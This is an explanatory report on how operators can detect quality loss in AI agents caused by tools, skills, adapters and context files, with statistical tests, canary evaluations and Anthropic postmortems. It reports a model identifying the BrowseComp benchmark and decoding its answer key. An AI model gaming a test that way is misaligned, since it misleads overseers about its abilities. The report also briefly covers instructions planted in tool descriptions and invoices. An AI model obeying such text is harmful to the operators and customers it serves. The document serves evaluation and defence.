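| | The message with the terminal command, after a filter had removed the command | 82% |
| Rate limit | The cause alone | 5% |
| | The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| | The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |
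| Missing permission | The cause alone | 0% |
| | The cause and "Please re-authorize to continue." | 28% |
| | The cause and the name of the login tool | 53% |

The agents generally followed the next step given in the message if they could and gave up if they could not. When a login expired, they could have logged in again with a tool they already had, and they usually did so if the message gave only the cause. Adding one sentence about a terminal command made most of them give up. The recovery rate fell most for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model tested, from 75% to 6%. GPT-5.5's rate fell by 18 percentage points. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models give more weight to written instructions, which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their latest models.

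A server's developer can rewrite the error message to name a tool. An operator usually cannot change a supplier's server, but can have a small model delete the suggested next steps from the message before the main model reads it. Deleting them worked for expired logins, but it would not help with rate limits or missing permissions, because the agents rarely recovered from those errors when they read only the cause.

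The wording made almost no difference for the other four types of failure, such as a missing field or a number in the wrong format, where the mistake was visible in the agent's own call.

These recovery rates show how strongly one sentence can affect an agent, but not how often this happens in practice. The survey found only 12 credential messages, from five servers, that called for an outside action when the server had a tool to make the repair. In the rate-limit test, the repeated call succeeded immediately, which a real service might not allow. Stopping after being refused permission can also be good judgment. The harm was often visible, since in 48 of the 68 runs that GPT-6 Astra ended without a repair, its last message left the problem to the user. The insurer would probably notice if its assistant began to refer every claim because the policy server had logged it out.

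### Wrong data and unchecked results

Outdated data produces no such signal. If repair prices have risen by 8% since the repair-cost server's last update, a job that now costs €5,000 appears as about €4,630. The figure is plausible, and nothing in the text shows its age. Xu and Wu cite two other studies from 2026 in which agents trusted incorrect tool output too readily.

Wrong instructions can do similar damage. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote their own skills and then solved tasks with them. The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some of the skills contained wrong instructions, stated confidently, although the agents also overlooked skills they had written and put effort into writing them that could have gone into the task.

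Even a tool that works correctly can weaken a model's reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) tested models on 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems for which running code was helpful but not sufficient. Access to a code tool raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. But when the reasoning was compared directly, models without the tool won up to 41.5% more often. Models with the tool tended to use the program's output in place of an argument. They made fewer arithmetic mistakes, and a larger share of their errors came from faulty logic or assumptions.

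An operator that scores only final answers would record this as an improvement. The written reasons also matter to the insurer, because handlers use them to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

### When a tool leaves out true records

Suppose the leak in the kitchen came from a washing-machine hose and lasted two months. The repair costs €4,200. The customer's policy file has ten standard clauses and one endorsement, an extra term the customer paid to add. Clause 7 excludes gradual water damage, but the endorsement covers it up to €5,000. The policy server returns the ten clauses but not the endorsement.

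The assistant notes the surveyor's finding that the leak lasted two months, quotes clause 7 and recommends refusal. The correct recommendation is to pay €4,200, even though the assistant's conclusion follows from the records it received and all of those records are true.

A handler who checks the reasoning will find that the surveyor reported a gradual leak and that clause 7 excludes it. The assistant is also likely to report high confidence because the clause is clear, so a rule that refers low-confidence cases to a handler would probably miss this one. If one customer in five has the endorsement, the assistant will wrongly refuse about one gradual-leak claim in five.

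Models are poor at noticing this kind of gap. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) asked models to identify what was missing from a text, and they performed badly, especially when little was missing. The proposed explanation is that missing text has no keys for the model's attention to match. Performance improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps. A policy server could mark a gap by returning a line such as "10 of 11 records shown".

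Having a second model review the answer may not solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied AI models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission leaves no phrase in the note for the checker to point to. A panel that reviewed the suspected errors confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 6.1% of the suspected omissions.

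The insurer's test set might reveal the fault. If 20 of its 500 claims depend on such an endorsement and the assistant used to get 17 of them right, getting those 17 wrong would lower the score from 85% to 81.6%. But if the test replays tool outputs recorded when the server was working, the score will stay at 85%. The insurer could check more directly by comparing the server's replies with its own policy database.

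The endorsement could be missing by accident, for example because the server returns at most ten records per call. A supplier that wanted to reduce payouts could get the same result by filtering out terms that favour customers. The assistant would give the same answers in both cases, and a valid digital signature on the server's code would not show which had happened. Deliberate manipulation can also occur at the other stages of a tool call. Xu and Wu cite research in which the most capable models were the most likely to follow instructions planted in tool descriptions.

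### When add-ons help and when they do not

Many add-ons make models much better at their work, so these failures do not mean that operators should avoid add-ons. Several groups have measured the effects of add-ons by running the same tasks with and without them. Besides tools and skills, they tested context files, which give a coding agent standing instructions about a software project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) are both studies of such files.

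| Study | Add-on | Test | Change with the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 158 desktop tools | 361 computer tasks, three runs each | OpenAI o3: 8.3% to 20.4% (15-step limit); Claude 4 Sonnet: 40.1% to 43.3% (50-step limit) |
| Li and colleagues, SkillsBench | Skills chosen by experts | 87 tasks, 18 combinations of model and harness | 33.9% to 50.5% |
| Han and colleagues | 98 public skills | 980 coding tasks, four combinations | 76.6% to 76.9% |
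| Gloaguen and colleagues | Context files by developers | 138 coding tasks, four agents | Up 2.4% on average, not statistically significant |
| Khatri | Context files, always loaded | 15 tasks for Claude Code, 17 for Codex | 53.3% to 55.6%; 58.8% to 56.9% |
| Song and colleagues | 30 sets of MCP tools | 25 question and coding datasets, six models | Average relative fall of 9.5% |

In OSWorld-MCP, overall accuracy rose for all six models and for a multi-agent system, at both step limits. The weakest result was for Qwen2.5-VL at the 50-step limit, where its overall score rose by only 0.9 points, it needed more steps, and it did slightly worse on the tasks where tools should have saved effort.

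The studies disagree largely because their add-ons fitted the tasks to different degrees. Jia and colleagues checked every tool by hand, and 72 of the candidate tools began as solutions to tasks in the test itself. SkillsBench rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which probably raised its average gain. Han and colleagues started from popular public skills and wrote ten tasks to suit each one. This should have favoured the skills, yet average performance barely changed.

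Song and colleagues, by contrast, gave models search and reference tools for exam questions and short programming problems that they could often solve unaided. They told the models to use the tools and counted only the runs in which the models did so. Their result shows that performance can decline when a model uses tools it may not need, but the size of the decline is uncertain because the paper's coding results are inconsistent. In the text, Mistral-3's loss is 22.2%, but the scores in the table imply losses of about 6% and 17% on the two coding tests.

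Individual skills can also have large effects even when the average effect is near zero. Han and colleagues classified four skills as helpful and two as harmful, using a 5% significance threshold. With 98 skills, about five such results would be expected by chance. But one skill, for a style of Python programming, lowered the score by 16 to 19 points in all four combinations of model and harness, which is hard to explain by chance. Another raised it by 10 to 22 points in all four. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks got worse with skills, by 7.4 points at most. The exam-scheduling task that DeepSeek failed was one of the two worst affected.

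The same skill may help one system and harm another. Cheng and colleagues ran the SkillsBench tasks on nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Cheng's team ran each condition only three times, so chance probably accounts for some of these reversals. When Han and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the harness, the measured effect of 40 of the 98 skills switched between positive and negative.

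The context-file studies found no clear effect on correctness, but neither rules out a modest one. Khatri's study had, by its own estimate, only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. The files did change how the agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used a particular Python tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Files the agents generated themselves raised costs by 20 to 23% without improving results. An add-on can therefore clearly change a model's behaviour without improving its answers.

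For these reasons, a supplier's published score is weak evidence. The insurer would learn more by running its own claims through its deployed model and harness, with and without each add-on. It should also vary the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy on questions a program could answer, but also made comparisons with tool-free reasoning more sensitive to the prompt's wording.

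## How large must a drop be before it can be told from normal variation?

If the insurer runs its 500 claims with and without an add-on, the two scores will probably differ even if the add-on does nothing. A drop is evidence of harm only if it is larger than the normal variation in the unmodified system's scores. That variation depends on the test, the servers and the grader, and the insurer can measure most of it.

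### Where the variation comes from

Random sampling is often the largest source of normal variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, using three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which runs they picked.

Suppose the insurer's assistant always gets 70% of the claims right and 5% wrong, and gets each of the remaining 25% right three times out of five. Its average score is 85%, but the score of a single run has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 1.1 percentage points.

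At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should remove this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues still found a standard deviation above 1.5 points. One cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. If two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the software picks, and that can change the rest of the answer.

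Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes research by the AI company Thinking Machines, which concluded that nearly all model services give inconsistent answers mainly because load, and hence batch size, varies. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of that work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched once the calculation no longer depended on batch size.

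A model's overall score can stay almost the same when individual results change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, repeated a test of 25,282 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. An identical rerun switched 1.3% of the results between right and wrong, and changing the serving software or hardware switched 2.4 to 2.8%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by at most 0.14 points. They may not cancel out as closely on a small test.

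Timeouts and hardware limits matter most for agents, which run programs as they work. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. Looser limits also let the agent use methods that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of differences below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the configurations are documented and matched.

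The same configuration can score differently when it is run twice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the leaderboard's maintainer ran it and 83% when Anthropic ran the same configuration. The test has only 89 tasks, so the gap is fewer than two tasks and could easily be due to chance. The system card also reports that one harness had 2.7 times as many timeouts as another, which made its scores noisier.

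The choice of tasks also adds variation, especially when the tasks are related. If the insurer's test had five similar claims from each of 100 storms, and the assistant always got all five right or all five wrong, the 500 claims would be only as informative as 100 unrelated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the estimated uncertainty of one reading test about three times as large. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that makes this correction.

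Faulty tasks also make a drop look smaller than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If 30% of the insurer's tasks had wrong reference answers that the assistant never matched, a 3-point drop on the sound tasks would lower the overall score by only 2.1 points.

Changing the judge that grades the answers can shift scores more than all of these effects. DRACO is a set of 100 research tasks scored by an AI judge. According to Anthropic, the choice of judge can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. Anthropic had to use a different judge because the original researchers' judge was no longer available. Operators should save the old version's answers so that, if they have to change judges, the new judge can score both versions.

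Scoring rules can also change a result by several points. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if tasks completed with help from a fallback model count as failures.

An unchanged judge usually adds much less noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), an AI classifier labeled 600 answers twice, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. The classifier accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons between models. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would.

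Kaplan also measured normal variation with a simple null test. Each model answered every question twice, and any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On 180 questions about self-interest, that difference was typically about 3 points. The unmodified model's score also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The insurer can measure its own system's variation by running the approved version several times before it installs anything new.

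### How many tasks a comparison needs

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* independent tasks, it is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 85% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points.

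A difference is significant at the 5% level if an unchanged system would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. The difference must be at least about 1.96 standard errors, which here is 4.4 points. A 3-point drop is 1.3 standard errors, so it is not significant. The insurer's 4-point drop, from 425 correct answers to 405, is not significant either.

A result that is not significant does not show that the system is unharmed. If the assistant really has become 3 points worse, this comparison will detect it only about 25% of the time. In other words, its power is 25%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which requires the following number of tasks per run:

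$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true scores before and after the change, and δ is the drop between them. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a drop from 85% to 82%, the formula gives about 2,400 tasks per run. Because δ is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

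### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

The insurer needs fewer tasks if both runs use the same claims and it compares the results claim by claim. This removes the variation caused by some claims being harder than others. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the claims whose result changed, because claims that both versions get right or both get wrong don't help determine which version is better.

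Let *b* be the number of claims that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. If the assistant is no worse, each changed result is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test that looks only for harm. It calculates how often *b* + *c* fair coins would give at least *b* heads:

$$P = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

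Suppose that 30 claims went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, which lowers the insurer's total from 425 to 405. Forty tosses of a fair coin give 30 or more heads only about once in 900 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 90 claims had gone from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, chance would produce a result at least that bad about 7% of the time, but the insurer could not tell the two cases apart from the totals alone because both end at 405.

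Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed. If 5% of tasks go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, the variance of the paired difference is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691. Substituting this for the expression in square brackets in the sample-size formula lowers the requirement from about 2,400 tasks to about 600.

The table gives the number of tasks needed to detect other drops from 85%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The paired column assumes that 2% of tasks go from wrong to right, whatever the size of the drop.

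| True drop | Tasks per run, independent runs | Tasks, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 100 |
| 5 points | 900 | 275 |
| 3 points | 2,400 | 600 |
| 1 point | 20,600 | 3,900 |
| 0.3 points | 224,000 | 37,500 |

Pairing helps less when more results change at random. If 10% of tasks changed from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, detecting the same 3-point drop would take about 1,500 paired tasks.

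Kübler and colleagues used paired tests to look for damage from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On Llama 3.3 70B, they detected a drop of 0.29 points across 20,282 tasks. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak, because they ran three tests and counted the drop as significant if any one of them was significant at the 5% level. The evidence for a 0.79-point drop on Llama 3.1 8B was much stronger, with a *P* value of about 0.00002.

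They also recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change, since these add cost but little information. In ten runs of one large test, the results for 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed, and the remaining questions still showed most of the changes that quantization caused. Removing such tasks is riskier when testing add-ons, because a tampered adapter might make the model fail a type of claim that it had always handled correctly, and the insurer would have removed the tasks that could reveal this.

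### Asking each task several times

Running each task more than once averages out some of the random variation. Miller gives a sample-size formula that includes the number of answers per task, *K*. If both versions answer each task *K* times, the formula is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\dfrac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The terms σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much each version's results vary when it repeats the same task. The term ω² measures how much the true change differs from task to task, and repeating tasks does not reduce it.

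In the insurer's example, the assistant is right 60% of the time on a quarter of the claims. If an add-on lowers that rate to 48%, the overall score falls by 3 points. The insurer needs about 1,090 claims to detect the drop if it collects one answer per claim, and about 240 if it collects five. Five answers per claim still means about 1,200 answers from each version, but experts have to agree on the correct decision for far fewer claims.

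*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers was typically larger than variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

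Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the test to reduce random variation. The results would describe a system that customers do not use, and the scores can become noisier. If the model has a 60% chance of getting a question right at its normal temperature, it may get that question right every time at a temperature of zero, and it may always miss a question on which it had a 40% chance. These all-or-nothing results increase the variation between questions.

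Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. The calculation behind that advice mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12. With the correct variance, the example requires about 730 questions.

When a test finds no significant drop, the insurer should still work out how large a drop it could have missed. If the paired score fell by 1 point with a standard error of 1.5 points, the 90% confidence interval would run from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 3.5. Kaplan reports such limits whenever a comparison shows no change. In Kaplan's experiments with LoRA adapters, the smallest detectable change on questions about self-interest was about 3 points when a model's answers were very consistent and about 6.5 to 11 points when they varied more. For a test with just 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

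### Damage limited to a few cases

If an add-on lowers accuracy by 30 points on 1% of claims, the overall score falls by only 0.3 points. Detecting that drop would take more than 200,000 tasks in each independent run, or tens of thousands of paired tasks.

The drop would be much easier to detect in a test of the affected claims alone. If accuracy on those claims falls from 85% to 55%, about 35 tasks per run are enough. The insurer could therefore divide its claims into types, such as storm damage and theft, and test each type separately.

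Testing many types of task increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 types and a 5% significance level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The insurer can keep the overall risk at or below 5% by using a level of 0.25% for each type. It would then need about 70 tasks of each type per run, or 1,400 in total. Kübler and colleagues describe a related test that finds the category with the clearest drop and checks whether that drop is clearer than chance would explain.

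In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan found that harmful training clearly changed two of seven kinds of behaviour but did not move the overall score. Separate scores help only if the categories match the damage. For example, scores by claim type would probably not reveal an adapter that does harm only when a trigger appears, such as a contractor's name.

### Why repeated checks need different tests

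An operator that tests its system every day will eventually get a false alarm. With 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The tests are often not independent, because each compares a new run with the same baseline. If the baseline run scored unusually high, the system may appear degraded day after day.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that operators should monitor language models the way factories monitor production. Operators would calculate a score after each interaction or test run and raise an alarm when a statistic based on the scores so far crosses a limit. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real damage. The article reports no experiments.

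CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is one such method, which the statistician Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations that would not be significant on any single day. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the formula:

$$U_i = \max(0,\; U_{i-1}+X_i-\mu_0-K)$$

For the insurer, *X*ᵢ is the error rate on day *i*, μ₀ is the normal error rate, and *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation. (This *K* is unrelated to the number of answers per task.) The sum *U* starts at zero and never falls below it. The alarm sounds when *U* exceeds a limit, *H*.

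Suppose the normal error rate is 15% and the standard deviation of the daily score is 1.1 points. The insurer sets *K* at half a standard deviation (0.55 points) and *H* at five standard deviations (5.5 points).

| Day | Error rate | Points above normal | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.8% | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 16.2% | 1.2 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 17.0% | 2.0 | 3.35 |
| 5 | 16.4% | 1.4 | 4.20 |
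| 6 | 17.0% | 2.0 | 5.65 |

No single day is significant at the 5% level, but the alarm sounds on day 6. These settings give one false alarm about every 930 days, according to a standard approximation. The chart would take about 10 days to detect a lasting increase of 1.1 percentage points in the error rate.

These figures assume that the insurer knows the normal error rate exactly. If the true rate is 15.55%, just over half a percentage point above the insurer's estimate, false alarms will occur about every 38 days. An estimate from a single run could easily be off by that much, since its standard error is 1.1 points. Averaging 20 baseline runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.25 points.

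Settings that suit one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to dialogues with two other models. The rule detected the planted drift in only 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Another detector in the study never raised an alarm because its code left out part of the formula. An operator can catch such a mistake by introducing a known fault and checking that the detector raises an alarm.

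### Tests that can stop at any time

An anytime-valid test lets an operator check the evidence after every task and stop whenever it likes, without increasing the risk of a false alarm. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) used this method to monitor changes in behaviour, and Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, apply it to accuracy. A simplified version of their formula is:

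$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda D_i)$$

The insurer picks claims at random and runs each one through both the approved version and the current version. For claim *i*, *D*ᵢ is 1 if only the approved version is right, −1 if only the current version is right, and 0 otherwise. The stake, λ, is between 0 and 1. The winnings, *W*, start at 1, and the insurer raises an alarm if they ever reach 20.

If the current version is no worse, the bets do not make money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 to at most 5%, however often the insurer checks. With a stake of 0.4, each claim that only the approved version gets right multiplies the winnings by 1.4, and each claim that only the current version gets right multiplies them by 0.6. After 30 claims of the first kind and 10 of the second, the winnings are about 146, well past 20.

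Because the betting test can stop at any time, it needs a larger maximum number of claims than a one-sided test with a fixed number. If 5% of claims go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, the betting test needs about 700 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, while the fixed test needs about 475. However, the betting test often finishes early, after about 480 claims on average.

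The betting test's running total also shrinks while the system is healthy. If the damage starts after 1,000 claims on which 2% of results changed in each direction, detecting it takes about 1,000 more claims on average. CUSUM doesn't build up this deficit because its total cannot fall below zero. It therefore suits continuous monitoring, while the betting test suits a decision about a single update.

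Zhou and colleagues use an AI judge to choose which answers people should check. Their method decides whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or made no important difference, and it needed fewer human labels than the alternatives they tried. They warn against checking too few of the answers that the judge is confident about. When people check few of them, each one that turns out to be wrong counts heavily in the estimate, so the betting-based test has to keep every stake small. One common method that checks few of these answers needed more human labels as the judge became more accurate.

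Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to check only the cases where the two versions disagree. If they make the same recommendation on 99.5% of claims, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points, whatever the correct decisions are. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, built an anytime-valid test on this principle and tried it on 785 pairs of models, including 70 pairs of language models fine-tuned with LoRA. The test approved 56% of harmless updates without any human labels. When it needed labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample of all cases.

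Balachandran's guarantees cover predictions with a definite right answer, such as whether to pay a claim, but not the quality of free text. Calibration needs a modified version of the method.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes an anytime-valid test of whether an update changed answers outside the area it was meant to affect. The insurer could use it to check whether an adapter for policy wording also changed decisions about repair costs. The test needs no labels, but it shows only where answers changed, not whether they got worse.

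All of these paired tests require access to the approved version. The insurer can keep an old adapter file, but it may not be able to call last month's version of a supplier's tool server.

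## Can a fixed set of test tasks catch the damage?

A canary evaluation is a fixed set of test tasks that an operator runs repeatedly through the live system to detect a loss of quality. (Engineers also use "canary" for the small group of users who receive a software update first.) With more tasks, the operator can detect smaller drops in quality. The choice of tasks and their route to the model determine which kinds of damage can affect the score.

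### Which tasks to include

The insurer's 500 past claims suit this purpose because they resemble the assistant's daily work and have agreed answers that a program can check. But a correct answer does not guarantee good work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes (pull requests, or PRs). The maintainers would have rejected many that passed SWE-bench's automated tests. The insurer's assistant could likewise recommend the right payment for the wrong reason, so a handler should also read a sample of its explanations.

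The most informative tasks are those the assistant sometimes fails. Suppose an add-on cuts the odds of success on every task by a quarter. If the assistant used to solve a task half the time, its odds fall from 1:1 to 0.75:1, a success rate of 42.9%. If it used to solve the task 99% of the time, its success rate barely changes. The last column shows how many tasks of each kind two independent runs would need to detect the damage, with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

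| Normal success rate | Rate with the add-on | Drop | Tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | 7.1 points | 760 |
| 85% | 81.0% | 4.0 points | 1,350 |
| 99% | 98.7% | 0.3 points | 16,700 |

Tasks that the assistant almost never solves respond just as weakly.

Public tests become less sensitive as models improve. SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, has 731 public tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. By September 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* listed a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with a newer test. Tasks from an operator's own work can be harder. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' private code, and the best system solved 38.8%.

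### How to run the tasks

The test claims should reach the model as customers' claims do, through the same version of the harness and with the same settings, all five add-ons loaded and the live tool servers responding. Each task should start a new session, and the insurer should spread the runs over the day, because some faults depend on the server or the hour. The log should record the version of every add-on and the model that answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's coding harness recorded switches from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model only in a separate log. Evaluators who did not search that log would have credited Fable 5 with the weaker model's answers.

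The grader's model version, instructions and scoring rules must stay the same every time. *AI Coding Tool Benchmark* (Tran, 2026) applied this approach to real add-ons, comparing nine set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including plugins, skill packs and a baseline with no add-on. All nine used the same model on the same three tasks, and three AI judges from different model families scored the code. A later round, *Eight Claude Code setups, three tasks, five judges* (2026), collected 1,080 judgments, and no set-up finished in the top two on all three tasks. With only three tasks, adding a fourth could easily change the ranking, however many judges score the code.

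Some tasks should stay secret. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model identified BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and decoded its answers. The changelog of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* shows that the effect on the model's score was small. Anthropic found 11 more problems with unintended solutions and reran them without the leaks. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

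An add-on's supplier may also recognise test tasks. The policy server receives a policy number with every call, so a dishonest supplier that learned the insurer's 500 test numbers could return complete records for those and incomplete ones for all other policies. The insurer could run 400 of the test claims routinely and use the other 100 only for important decisions. If the model's results hold steady on the 400 but get worse on the 100, one possible reason is that the 400 policy numbers have leaked.

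Tasks also need replacing as policies and prices change. The insurer should run new tasks through the approved version before relying on them, and should compare versions only on tasks that both have attempted. In April 2026 the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" because its accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft found the mistake, which was comparing an earlier run of 6 tasks with a later run of 30. On the six tasks the runs shared, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented fact.

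### Testing confidence, error-noticing and caution

An accuracy score cannot reveal a loss of calibration, but the same tasks can if the assistant states its confidence in each answer. The Brier score is a standard measure:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the stated confidence for task *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose the approved assistant states 95% confidence on 400 claims and gets 25 wrong. It states 60% on the other 100 and gets 50 wrong. Its accuracy is 85% and its Brier score is 0.099. If an add-on makes it state 95% on every claim, accuracy stays at 85%, but the Brier score rises to 0.138. A fall in accuracy also raises the Brier score, so the insurer should count confident errors as well. In this example they rise from 25 to 75.

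The insurer can plant errors to test whether the assistant notices them. An invoice might have items that do not add up to its total, or a survey might describe a different address. Each altered file needs an unaltered twin, because an assistant that flags every file would otherwise get a perfect score. The insurer can also ask questions that assume something false. One Anthropic system card reports these separately from ordinary factual questions. It also has separate coding, computer use and web browsing tests of whether agents obey instructions planted in the material they read.

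Tests of caution should include claims above the assistant's authority, files missing a required survey, and invoices containing hidden instructions. For some of these, the correct answer is a referral, so an add-on that suppresses referrals now lowers the score. But thirty such tasks will reveal only a large change. The insurer should report their results separately from those for the 500 claims.

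### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Two Anthropic postmortems describe the best-documented cases of a company's tests missing a real loss of quality. The faults were all Anthropic's own, so the cases are evidence about detection but not about how often third-party add-ons do harm.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on 25 August sometimes produced out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. Around the same date, a change to the token-selection code exposed a compiler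 bug that could discard the most probable token. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a bad line may see the program fail, fix the line and pass the task. A test that scores only the final result records a success, even though the agent needed more steps. Counting retries, tokens and tool calls per task would be more likely to show the difference.

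With these shares of requests affected, a small canary would have had trouble detecting the routing error. Suppose the error halved accuracy on the requests it affected, from 85% to 42.5%. At 0.8% of requests, the overall score would fall by 0.3 points, far too little to detect with 500 tasks. At 16%, it would fall by 6.8 points, which 500 tasks could detect, but only if they ran during the hours when the share was that high. Follow-up messages also tended to return to the same server, so an operator who ran all the tasks in one session might have hit the fault on nearly every task or on none.

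### Anthropic's changes of March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the company's coding products. The model's weights and the API stayed the same, so this case is more like a faulty add-on.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make Claude Code faster. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting, but Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. An operator is less likely to make this kind of mistake if it decides how large a loss to accept before seeing the test results.

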